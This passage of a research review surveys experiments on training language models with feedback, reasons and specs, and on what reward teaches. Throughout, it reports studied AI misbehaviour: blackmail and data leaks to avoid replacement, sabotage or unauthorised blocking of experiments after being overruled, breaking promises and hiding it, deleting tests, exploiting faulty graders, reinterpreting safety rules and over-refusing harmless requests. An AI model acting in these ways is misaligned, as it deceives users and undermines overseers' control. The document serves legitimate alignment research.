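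The main test was to design molecules that bind to six proteins involved in disease. Each molecule's score combined its suitability as a drug with a docking program's estimate of how strongly it would bind. The feedback also listed chemical properties and similar known compounds. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a molecule that binds weakly because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would attach it to a particular part of the protein. A chemist can tell from this explanation what to add, but not from a score of 5.0.

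Feedback Descent reached an average score of 9.91, compared with 8.90 for REINVENT, a specialised reinforcement learning method. The best molecules in a database of 260,000 averaged 9.89. The lab reports that Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer docking calculations than REINVENT. Feedback Descent also had a general language model's knowledge of chemistry and received facts about the proteins that REINVENT did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using written feedback instead of numerical scores.

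Lee and colleagues isolated the role of the comments by changing them while keeping the language model the same.

| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full comments | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None | 8.13 |
| Comments about other molecules | 7.81 |

Without the comments, information about which molecule was better hardly helped, so the language model's prior knowledge cannot explain the result on its own. Comments about the wrong molecules were worse than no comments. The method did tolerate some errors. With half the comments shuffled, the score for one protein fell only from 10.62 to 10.21. But with a quarter shuffled it fell to 9.28, so the results vary too much to estimate how many wrong comments are acceptable.

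The molecule experiments search for one good design at a time and do not test whether anything carries over to new tasks. Editing a prompt tests this, because the same prompt must work on new questions. Lee and colleagues used Feedback Descent to edit Qwen3-8B's prompts for four tasks, including answering questions that require several documents. On new questions of that kind, the model scored 60.0% with the edited prompt, compared with 43.3% after training its weights with GRPO and 42.3% with the original prompt. Feedback Descent also beat GRPO on the other three tasks, by 3 to 21 points.

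Editing a prompt has limits when the model lacks the necessary skill. When Song and colleagues tried Feedback Descent on their own tasks, accuracy on Knights and Knaves stayed at about 5.5%, while their methods for training the weights reached over 80%. Feedback Descent raised the score for stories from 4.20 to 8.25, better than GRPO. But it scored 5.30, below the original model's 5.71, on WritingBench, which covers a wider range of writing. A better prompt can apparently bring out an ability the model already has, but advice suited to stories can make other writing worse.

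### Using language to train a better reward model

Richer feedback can also help train a reward model, even though the policy then learns from numerical rewards. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues successfully trained reward models on several types of feedback besides comparisons, but they simulated the feedback, so it contained no human misunderstandings.

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues addressed a problem closer to alignment. If reviewers prefer safe answers to dangerous ones, an ordinary reward model may learn to favour refusals, an unintended goal that also fits the comparisons. The policy then refuses harmless requests too. The researchers trained the reward model to rewrite the rejected answer as the preferred one, rather than to give the preferred answer a higher score. They call this language feedback, although nobody wrote any comments and the method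 used the same comparisons as ordinary RLHF.

The rewritten answer supplies a reward for each token. Suppose the policy's answer to a dangerous request begins "Making bombs is unsafe. If you need" and the reward model would have continued "If you" with "don't". The tokens up to "you" get +1 because they match the rewrite, and "need" gets −1. Later tokens get −1 if the reward model would have produced a different token and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore learns which part of its answer to change.

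In safety training with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary RLHF lowered a helpfulness score from −2.65 to −12.23, while the token rewards lowered it only to −4.03. The token rewards also made the model safer. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's on safety grounds at a rate of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for ordinary RLHF. In another experiment, on summarising dialogue, 61% of the preferred summaries in the training data were the longer of the two. Ordinary RLHF made a smaller model's summaries about 15 tokens longer, while the token rewards added only about 2. Zhou and colleagues also report improvements on out-of-distribution prompts.

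They repeated both experiments with the token rewards added up into a single number for each answer. This still prevented the longer summaries, so the improvement on that bias came from a more accurate reward rather than more frequent feedback. In the safety experiment, however, the larger model's helpfulness was −8.22 with the single number, about midway between ordinary RLHF and the token rewards. Preserving helpfulness therefore depended partly on rewards that identified the tokens at fault.

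## Experiments that teach the reasons for good behaviour

The experiments with written feedback rarely separated reasons from corrections. Researchers can test the effect of reasons more directly by giving learners the same ambiguous experience with different explanations.

### Explaining which feature mattered

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. In one experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could find it using any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. An agent's choice showed which property it had learned to look for, just as moving the coin in CoinRun shows what an agent has learned to pursue.

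Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to recognise. Other agents earned rewards in the same way but also had to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature, for instance that an object was correct because no other object had its shape. In the test, these agents received no explanations but chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time.

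The agents started with no knowledge of language, so they needed many similar explanations. In several variations on related tasks, Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations of what the agent had just done helped much more than explanations about other objects in the room, and explanations from unrelated rooms did not help at all. Training agents to reconstruct everything they saw gave them far more information but could not replace the explanations. Supplying the explanations as input didn't work either, probably because an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. Song and colleagues later found a similar contrast between predicting critiques and only reading them.

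Language models can also use such explanations without further training. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that models generalised in an odd-one-out task when their prompts included either explanations or step-by-step reasoning. In both papers, though, the explanations identified the feature that earned the reward but gave no reason for wanting an object with that feature.

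### The same preferences with different reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave language models reasons of that second kind. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and the training that teaches a model how to behave. In this stage, known as synthetic document finetuning, the model learns to predict generated documents that discuss its model spec, including the reasons for the spec's requirements. The documents resemble the articles, reports and discussions found in pretraining data. The model then imitates conversations that demonstrate the desired behaviour. Nobody comments on the model's own attempts, so the method tests explanations given in advance rather than as feedback.

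The first experiment used conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability, favour American things, or just like the taste. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to support for America. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both on the same cheese conversations.

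The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations covered none of these subjects. They fit both values equally well, so in the Bayesian account of ambiguity, the documents would have changed the learner's starting beliefs. Models that read the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

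Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as the published materials allowed, on six models. They wanted to separate two possible effects. Documents that praise affordability might make a model favour affordable things whatever it learns next, or they might change what it learns from the cheese conversations. Only the second effect would show that a reason guides generalisation. They measured it by comparing four versions of each model:

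extra effect = (both − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

Suppose a model favours affordable options 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with only the cheese conversations, 60% with only the documents and 70% with both. The documents add 25 points when the cheese conversations follow and 20 points when they don't, so the extra effect is 5 points.

Across the six models and two values, the extra effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve comparisons, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama had the effect for America (16 points) but not for affordability. In three models, training on the documents about America produced more pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. Some of the inconsistency may be due to chance, because Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, while Li and colleagues averaged over four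 training runs. But the repeat suggests that the result depends heavily on the model, and that part of it comes from the documents promoting a value directly.

### Accepting replacement

In a more serious test, the model was in charge of a company's email. While reading messages, it discovered that the company might replace it, and it could prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. Li and colleagues wrote a spec for such situations. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training conversations were short exchanges without tools, so they looked very different from the test.

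Li and colleagues compared their method with a baseline based on deliberative alignment, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2024. In deliberative alignment, a model writes its reasoning and its answer with the spec in its prompt. Developers then train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without the spec in the prompt. The full method continues with reinforcement learning, which the baseline omitted.

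The table shows how often each model took a harmful action. Baines and colleagues ran the repeat tests on the models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Repeat test | Qwen3-32B | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then the same conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

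Baines and colleagues also trained their own versions and got similar results, which makes this finding much more secure than the one about cheese. The baseline also learned from conversations that included reasoning about the spec, so the comparison tests the effect of adding documents about the spec in midtraining, not the effect of having reasons at all. The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5, but on Qwen3 most of the improvement came from the conversations.

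The advantage of midtraining can disappear when a model trains on enough conversations. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models with midtraining needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same rate of harmful actions, not counting the documents. When Qwen3 trained on the largest number of conversations that included reasoning, its rate of harmful actions was close to zero with or without midtraining, though a harder test might still have shown a difference. Each result came from a single training run.

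### Rules, explained rules and more rules

Developers disagree about whether a spec should rely on clear rules or explain the values behind them. A model that learns the purpose of a rule might work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't mention. But values can be vague, and a longer list of rules would cover more cases.

Li and colleagues tested this with three specs that shared the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. For the coding agent, the bare rule might be "never remove a test". Subrules might also forbid skipping tests or writing code that detects them, while an explanation would say what tests are for. They used the same amount of training data for each spec, so the experiment comes unusually close to separating the effect of reasons from the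 effect of detail.

Both additions reduced harmful actions in the email test. Reasons helped more than detail, most clearly with a failure that Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

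It is harder for a model to find a loophole in a rule's purpose than in the rule itself. However, Li and colleagues identified policy misuse from the reasoning that models wrote before acting, and that reasoning may not reflect what caused the actions. The experiment also tested only one set of rules in one family of scenarios. Better subrules might have worked as well as the explanations.

### Declining with and without ethical reasons

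Anthropic has applied similar ideas to Claude, its family of commercial models. Some models in the Claude 4 generation would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this. In most of the experiments, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included them.

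In their first attempt, they generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate those responses. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses with an instruction added to the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training, as in deliberative alignment. The model again declined to misbehave in every response, but it discussed its values more fully. In one response generated without the instruction, an AI system that assesses damaged fishing boats compares the risks and rejects sabotage in a sentence or two. In one generated with it, an AI system in a different scenario lists its obligations, including its opposition to deception, and plans to raise its objection openly.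 Training on these fuller responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Datasets cut to 8,000 responses each gave similar results, so the difference did not come from the number of examples.

In the most efficient dataset, which looked nothing like the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, wants to let automatic defences cut off more of the network without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs and suggests ways to respond faster, but it leaves the people responsible for the grid to decide how much the defences can cut off on their own.

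| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice also seems to have improved the model's behaviour more generally. On a broader automated assessment of alignment, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour, ahead of the model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Commercial models differ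 in many other ways, so the comparison within the experiment is stronger evidence.

### Were the reasons responsible?

Every response in the test-like datasets showed correct behaviour, so the improvement must have come from something else in the text. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the extra instruction could also have changed the responses' tone, how carefully they treated the problem and their overall quality. No version of the experiment used responses that were equally good in other respects but gave no reasons.

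Claude wrote each response in the advice dataset with an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution (its model spec). It then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Without this rewrite, the model trained on the data misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. Leaving out a similar rewrite of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%. Instructing Claude to follow the constitution was therefore not enough by itself to achieve the lower rate. Rewriting the responses may have added better reasons, removed bad advice or made the answers more consistent, but the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

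Variety in the training data helps even when it adds no reasons for good behaviour. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on harmful requests. They kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need and made the system prompts more varied. The model's behaviour in the three tests improved faster than it did with the original prompts.

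Google DeepMind found that good examples can teach a model unintended behaviour. Its interpretability team adapted the methods of Li and Kutasov to give Gemini 3 Flash desirable traits. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the team wrote examples of it doing so. Each example was reasonable, but after training the model asked for clarification even when someone asked "What is 1+1?". The team then built a tool to search a whole dataset for repeated patterns and found, for instance, that more than a fifth of responses began by validating the user's feelings. Removing those responses made the trained model validate feelings less often but did not change how well it resisted a simulated patient's delusions, which was what the researchers were testing.

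On the main question, Google DeepMind's results support those of Li and Kutasov. Training on conversations improved the model's scores on all four alignment tests, at least slightly. The tests included long conversations and tasks with tools, although the training conversations were single exchanges. Midtraining improved scores on most of the tests, and its gains often added to those from conversations. But the team worked on midtraining for many weeks before getting a positive result, and midtraining often damaged the model's other abilities. The team suspects that documents work better when they explain how to weigh traits against each other and when not to apply them, but it did not test this separately.

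### Documents and stories about a well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude misbehaved in the blackmail scenario because its safety training had covered mostly ordinary chat. In an unfamiliar situation, the model might draw on what it had read about AI in pretraining and continue the scenario as a dramatic story. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

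The researchers therefore trained models on generated documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and none were specifically about blackmail. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The most effective documents imitated ordinary pretraining text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might write about their country's constitution. When the researchers presented the same content as chats, the model remembered less of it. They think a model learns facts about the world mainly from documents, whereas a chat might teach it that an assistant makes such claims, whether or not they are true.

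Adding about 12,000 stories, many of which showed characters setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. It remains unclear why the stories helped, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had obtained a negative result with different documents, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, and another on the same number about AI systems that choose badly. The documents included the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received reasoning training on mathematics, code and related questions, but no safety training.

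The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On tasks with tools, the three had similar average scores. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about misbehaviour did best. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the model more alert to alignment problems, which would help it learn good behaviour later. Inoculation prompting, which is based on a related idea, changes what a model learns from examples of bad behaviour by changing the instructions that accompany them.

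OpenAI's documents described AI systems in fictional scenarios and did not teach the model its own spec. The later training also did not include demonstrations of the intended behaviour, which Li and colleagues found necessary for the full effect. OpenAI's result therefore doesn't contradict theirs, but it shows that a large amount of text about well-behaved AI (here, 340 million tokens) isn't enough by itself.

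### When later training conflicts with the reasons

Teaching a model reasons early in training is useful only if they still affect its behaviour after later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and then gave all four reinforcement learning. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth, and their alignment continued to improve. But the reinforcement learning used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

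Baines and colleagues studied what happens when later training conflicts with earlier training. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that gives priority to crews that have had less work. Another set described clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens from one set or the other. They then trained each copy to imitate 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. Finally, they tested the copies on assignments where the charter and profit favoured different crews.

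| Assignments used in training | Charter documents: followed the charter | Profit documents: maximised profit |
|---|---|---|
| All consistent with both goals | 90% | 92% |
| 2% consistent only with the other goal | 13% | 46% |

The first row repeats the cheese result with a larger model and a clearer effect. In the second row, just 164 conflicting examples were enough to reverse each copy's preference. The other 8,028 assignments contained no information about which goal was intended, so even an ideal learner would give great weight to 164 consistent examples. This is a problem for developers because real training data contains mistakes. If a grader accepts deleted tests in 2% of a coding agent's tasks, those could be the only tasks that distinguish repairing code from satisfying the grader.

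The explained spec from Li and colleagues gave more protection. Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 and replaced some of the good responses with ones that violated the spec. With 2% of responses replaced, harmful actions in the email test rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, and from 44% to 65% without it. With 20% replaced, the midtrained model returned to the starting model's rate of 67%. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the responses violated the spec. Li and colleagues had reported a more gradual rise for Qwen2.5, but their curve began at about 50%, which left little room for an increase. The same training had produced a rate of 5% elsewhere in their paper.

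The method of later training also matters. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model on assignments that fitted both goals, using either imitation or reinforcement learning. After imitation, the copy that had read about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a copy that had read unrelated text. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both copies usually chose the cheapest crew, even though the rewards had never favoured profit over the charter. Comparing prices may be easier to learn than applying several conditions in order, much as colour was easier than shape for Lampinen and colleagues' agents.

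These results broadly agree with Geodesic's toy model, in which an early lead for a good motive can last if all motives earn the same reward, but not if a bad one earns more. The Gemma experiment is an exception, because the charter lost most of its lead without any difference in reward.

### Rules that no example demonstrated

Developers hope that a model will follow its principles in situations that no training example covers. To test this, Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses in the assignments. This time every assignment followed the charter. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had not. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit was smaller still when the documents described these two clauses in general terms instead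 of working through cases.

The results were worse for an invented programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons. The models read descriptions of eight unusual rules and then imitated programs that used only four of them. As they practised, they followed the other four rules less often. They may have learned from the programs that Python 4 differs from ordinary Python only in the four rules that the programs used.

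However, neither experiment is a good test of whether teaching reasons helps. The documents about the charter explained that clerks follow each clause because their objective is to apply the charter exactly, which gives a goal but not a reason why the clauses are worth following. The rule that a programming language writes "AND" in capitals also can't be deduced from a principle. The models had to remember these rules. The stress test shows that describing a rule is a weak way to teach it, but does not show whether explaining the rule's purpose would work better.

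### Reciting a principle without acting on it

A model may memorise its spec without internalising it, stating the principles but not acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this by comparing many experimental models. Those that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about their values and blackmailed less often. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had partly internalised the constitution. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved memory and behaviour independently. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

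Other experiments found a clearer gap between what models said and what they did. Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. In the shipping experiment, one copy of the model followed the charter 90% of the time and another followed it 13% of the time, yet both endorsed it about equally when asked. After reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the Gemma model sometimes quoted the charter word for word while narrowing down its options, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the clauses or was ignoring them.

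An interview is therefore a poor way to check whether an explanation has changed a model's goals. Even a test of behaviour works only if following the principle requires the model to give up something else it has learned to pursue. Baines and colleagues varied how much the model had to give up, using the price of the crew that the charter favoured. The copy trained only on ambiguous assignments kept following the charter as the price rose, but the copy trained with 2% conflicting examples followed it much less often when the favoured crew was expensive.

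### New scenarios

The email and blackmail scenarios have become well known, so a low score on them may be weaker evidence about how newer models behave. Claude Opus 4.5, the first commercial model to which Anthropic applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, scored 0% on the original tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures in new simulations. In one, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that it believes would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, but its managers overrule it and say the decision is final.

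Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model did, but Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs and told the team. Opus 4.6 did the same in 13 runs, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these figures do not estimate how often models would act this way in real use. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test, and others may have suspected it without writing it.

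The open interventions raise a difficulty for teaching ethical reasons, because a model that cares about a principle may act on it even when the people in charge have decided otherwise. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not sabotage work it has been told to do. The simulations cannot show whether training on reasons made open intervention more likely, since GPT-5.5 also intervened openly in 7 of 20 runs and DeepSeek V4 in 8.

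## Experiments on what reward teaches beyond the task

A model trained only on scores is never told the reasons for them, but it can still learn something broader than how to do the task. Suppose a coding agent gets a score of 1 for deleting a failing test. It may learn a trick that works on one kind of test suite, or it may learn to cheat wherever cheating raises its score. It may begin to base its choices on what its grader seems likely to reward. It may even start to behave like a dishonest assistant in situations unrelated to code. Researchers have tested for each of these outcomes.

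### Shortcuts and motives

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested for shortcuts with puzzles in which a model must work out a logical rule from examples. Suppose a puzzle shows ten cards, marks only the three red ones as acceptable, and asks for the rule. The intended answer is "accept red cards", but "accept cards 2, 5 and 9" also gives the right verdict on all ten, though it can't be used to judge an eleventh. A checker that tests only the verdicts passes both answers. Models trained on such rewards systematically stopped inferring rules and listed the individual cases instead.

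EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests whether models that learn to exploit some kinds of faulty checker also exploit others. Its collection of coding problems has 26 kinds of faulty checker and one secure one. The simplest faulty checkers accept any program that contains a particular comment. In a harder kind, the checker calculates the expected output from the same input that it gives the program, so the program can replace that input with one that has a known answer. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models much more often exploited kinds of fault they had not practised on, whether or not the prompt asked them to.

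These models had learned more than a list of tricks, but their behaviour doesn't show what motivated it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which concerns what a model does, from reward-seeking, which concerns why. A well-known simulated boat hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking coding agent may fix the code properly because it expects a grader to notice cheating.

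### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking agent should change its behaviour if it comes to believe that its grader wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore defines reward-seeking as how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show this, because the model can act on beliefs it never mentions. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt can also give misleading results. GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test, and submitted code in the style the user wanted. Another model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users was reward-seeking.

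Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs with synthetic document finetuning instead. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as style guides, meeting transcripts and academic papers. One set might state that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards building lists in Python with compact list comprehensions rather than longer for-loops. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show a model complying, because the model being trained might then simply imitate it.

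Teaching one belief at a time did not work, because models drew conclusions about everyone else. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to use comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues solved this by making two parties disagree. They train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences. The method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, then compares the copies:

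grader gap = R(grader wants *f*, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want *f*)

R is the share of answers with feature *f*, here comprehensions. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is +50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model followed users' preferences over the grader's, and near zero if it followed neither.

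Differences in percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move. To combine results from different tasks, Højmark and colleagues convert each share R to log-odds, log(R ÷ (1 − R)), before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 60% then counts as 0.41, and a rise from 98% to 99% as 0.70.

### Growing sensitivity to the grader in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the public never used these versions. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

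Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint, whichever party opposed the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or had reasoned for longer and so had more chance to remember them, and found that neither accounted for the growth. The growth was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of their four main evaluations, and they do not know why.

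Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree about whether finishing the task or being honest matters more. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
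|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that its developer's leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint became more honest after reading either set, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. A second task, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in the run and a large one later.

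In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that keeping its word would make the grader's unit tests fail. It made the promise and broke it without telling the user. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript because it was striking, but it is a clear case of a model recalling what its developer wants and acting on something else.

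The comparison between checkpoints shows that the change happened during reinforcement learning, but not which part of the training caused it. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition is designed to help identify that. There was only one run, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and no parallel run with richer feedback.

### Testing the method on models with known habits

A measurement like this could favour the grader regardless of which model is tested. To check, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, the larger GPT-OSS model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please every time. For example, the copy trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

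The copy trained to please users did less well, and on average it leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy itself, which had learned its role least thoroughly and came from a model that already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but the absolute size of any gap remains somewhat uncertain. Changes between versions of the same model are more reliable, because any bias in the documents affects every version.

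Two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Redwood had rewarded them for passing unit tests without checking how they did it, and both learned to edit the test files. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the Kimi model's tendency to reward hack was weaker.

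Models that had learned to tamper with tests also became more willing to write code in whatever style they thought the grader preferred, such as using for-loops or comprehensions. The documents never mentioned test files, and neither style is more dishonest than the other, so this is good evidence that rewarding one kind of cheating can teach a more general tendency to cater to the grader.

### The null result on Olmo 3

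Researchers can test the o3 finding outside OpenAI with the open model Olmo 3, because its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. vigji tried this in December 2026 during ARENA, an AI safety course, and the effect did not replicate. The code, training documents and all outputs are public, so others can investigate why.

The simplest explanation is that Olmo 3 never became reward-seeking. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters, and it probably received far less reinforcement learning than o3. Its developers also trained it first on demonstrations and preference comparisons, which may have given it stable habits that later rewards did not change. Even a much larger model may show little effect, as Kimi K2.5 did before Redwood trained it.

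The measurement could also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only reflect a poor set-up. A model can answer direct questions about the grader correctly and still fail to recall the information while writing code. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests an alternative that takes less work, which is to write the belief into the beginning of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. This would not reveal motives that the model never puts into words.

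Reinforcement learning did make Olmo 3 more aware of being assessed. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* counted how often the model remarked that it might be in a test. These remarks became more common during imitation training, almost disappeared during training on preference comparisons, and increased again during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. About three more weeks of that reinforcement learning roughly doubled their frequency. This is compatible with vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without trying to please whoever set it.

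The earlier claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead people also failed to replicate in the one setting where ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* tested it. The post notes that the original programming experiment rewarded models for passing only the two easiest tests for each problem. Findings about what reward teaches can depend heavily on such design choices, and the growth in o3's grader gap still comes from a single run.

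### From cheating at code to sabotage

Rewards can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with a grader. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that reward hacking could have this effect. They gave models information about reward hacks, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating worked. The models began to misbehave in other tests at about the point in training when they learned to exploit the reward. Some tried to sabotage safety research, although the coding rewards gave them no credit for it.

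One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training strengthens whichever character best fits the rewarded behaviour. Deleting a test to fool a developer is more typical of a dishonest programmer than of an honest one with a single odd habit. If training strengthens the dishonest character, the model also picks up that character's other habits. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) cites experiments that support this explanation. Researchers found patterns of internal activity that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening those patterns made models misbehave more on a wide range of tasks.

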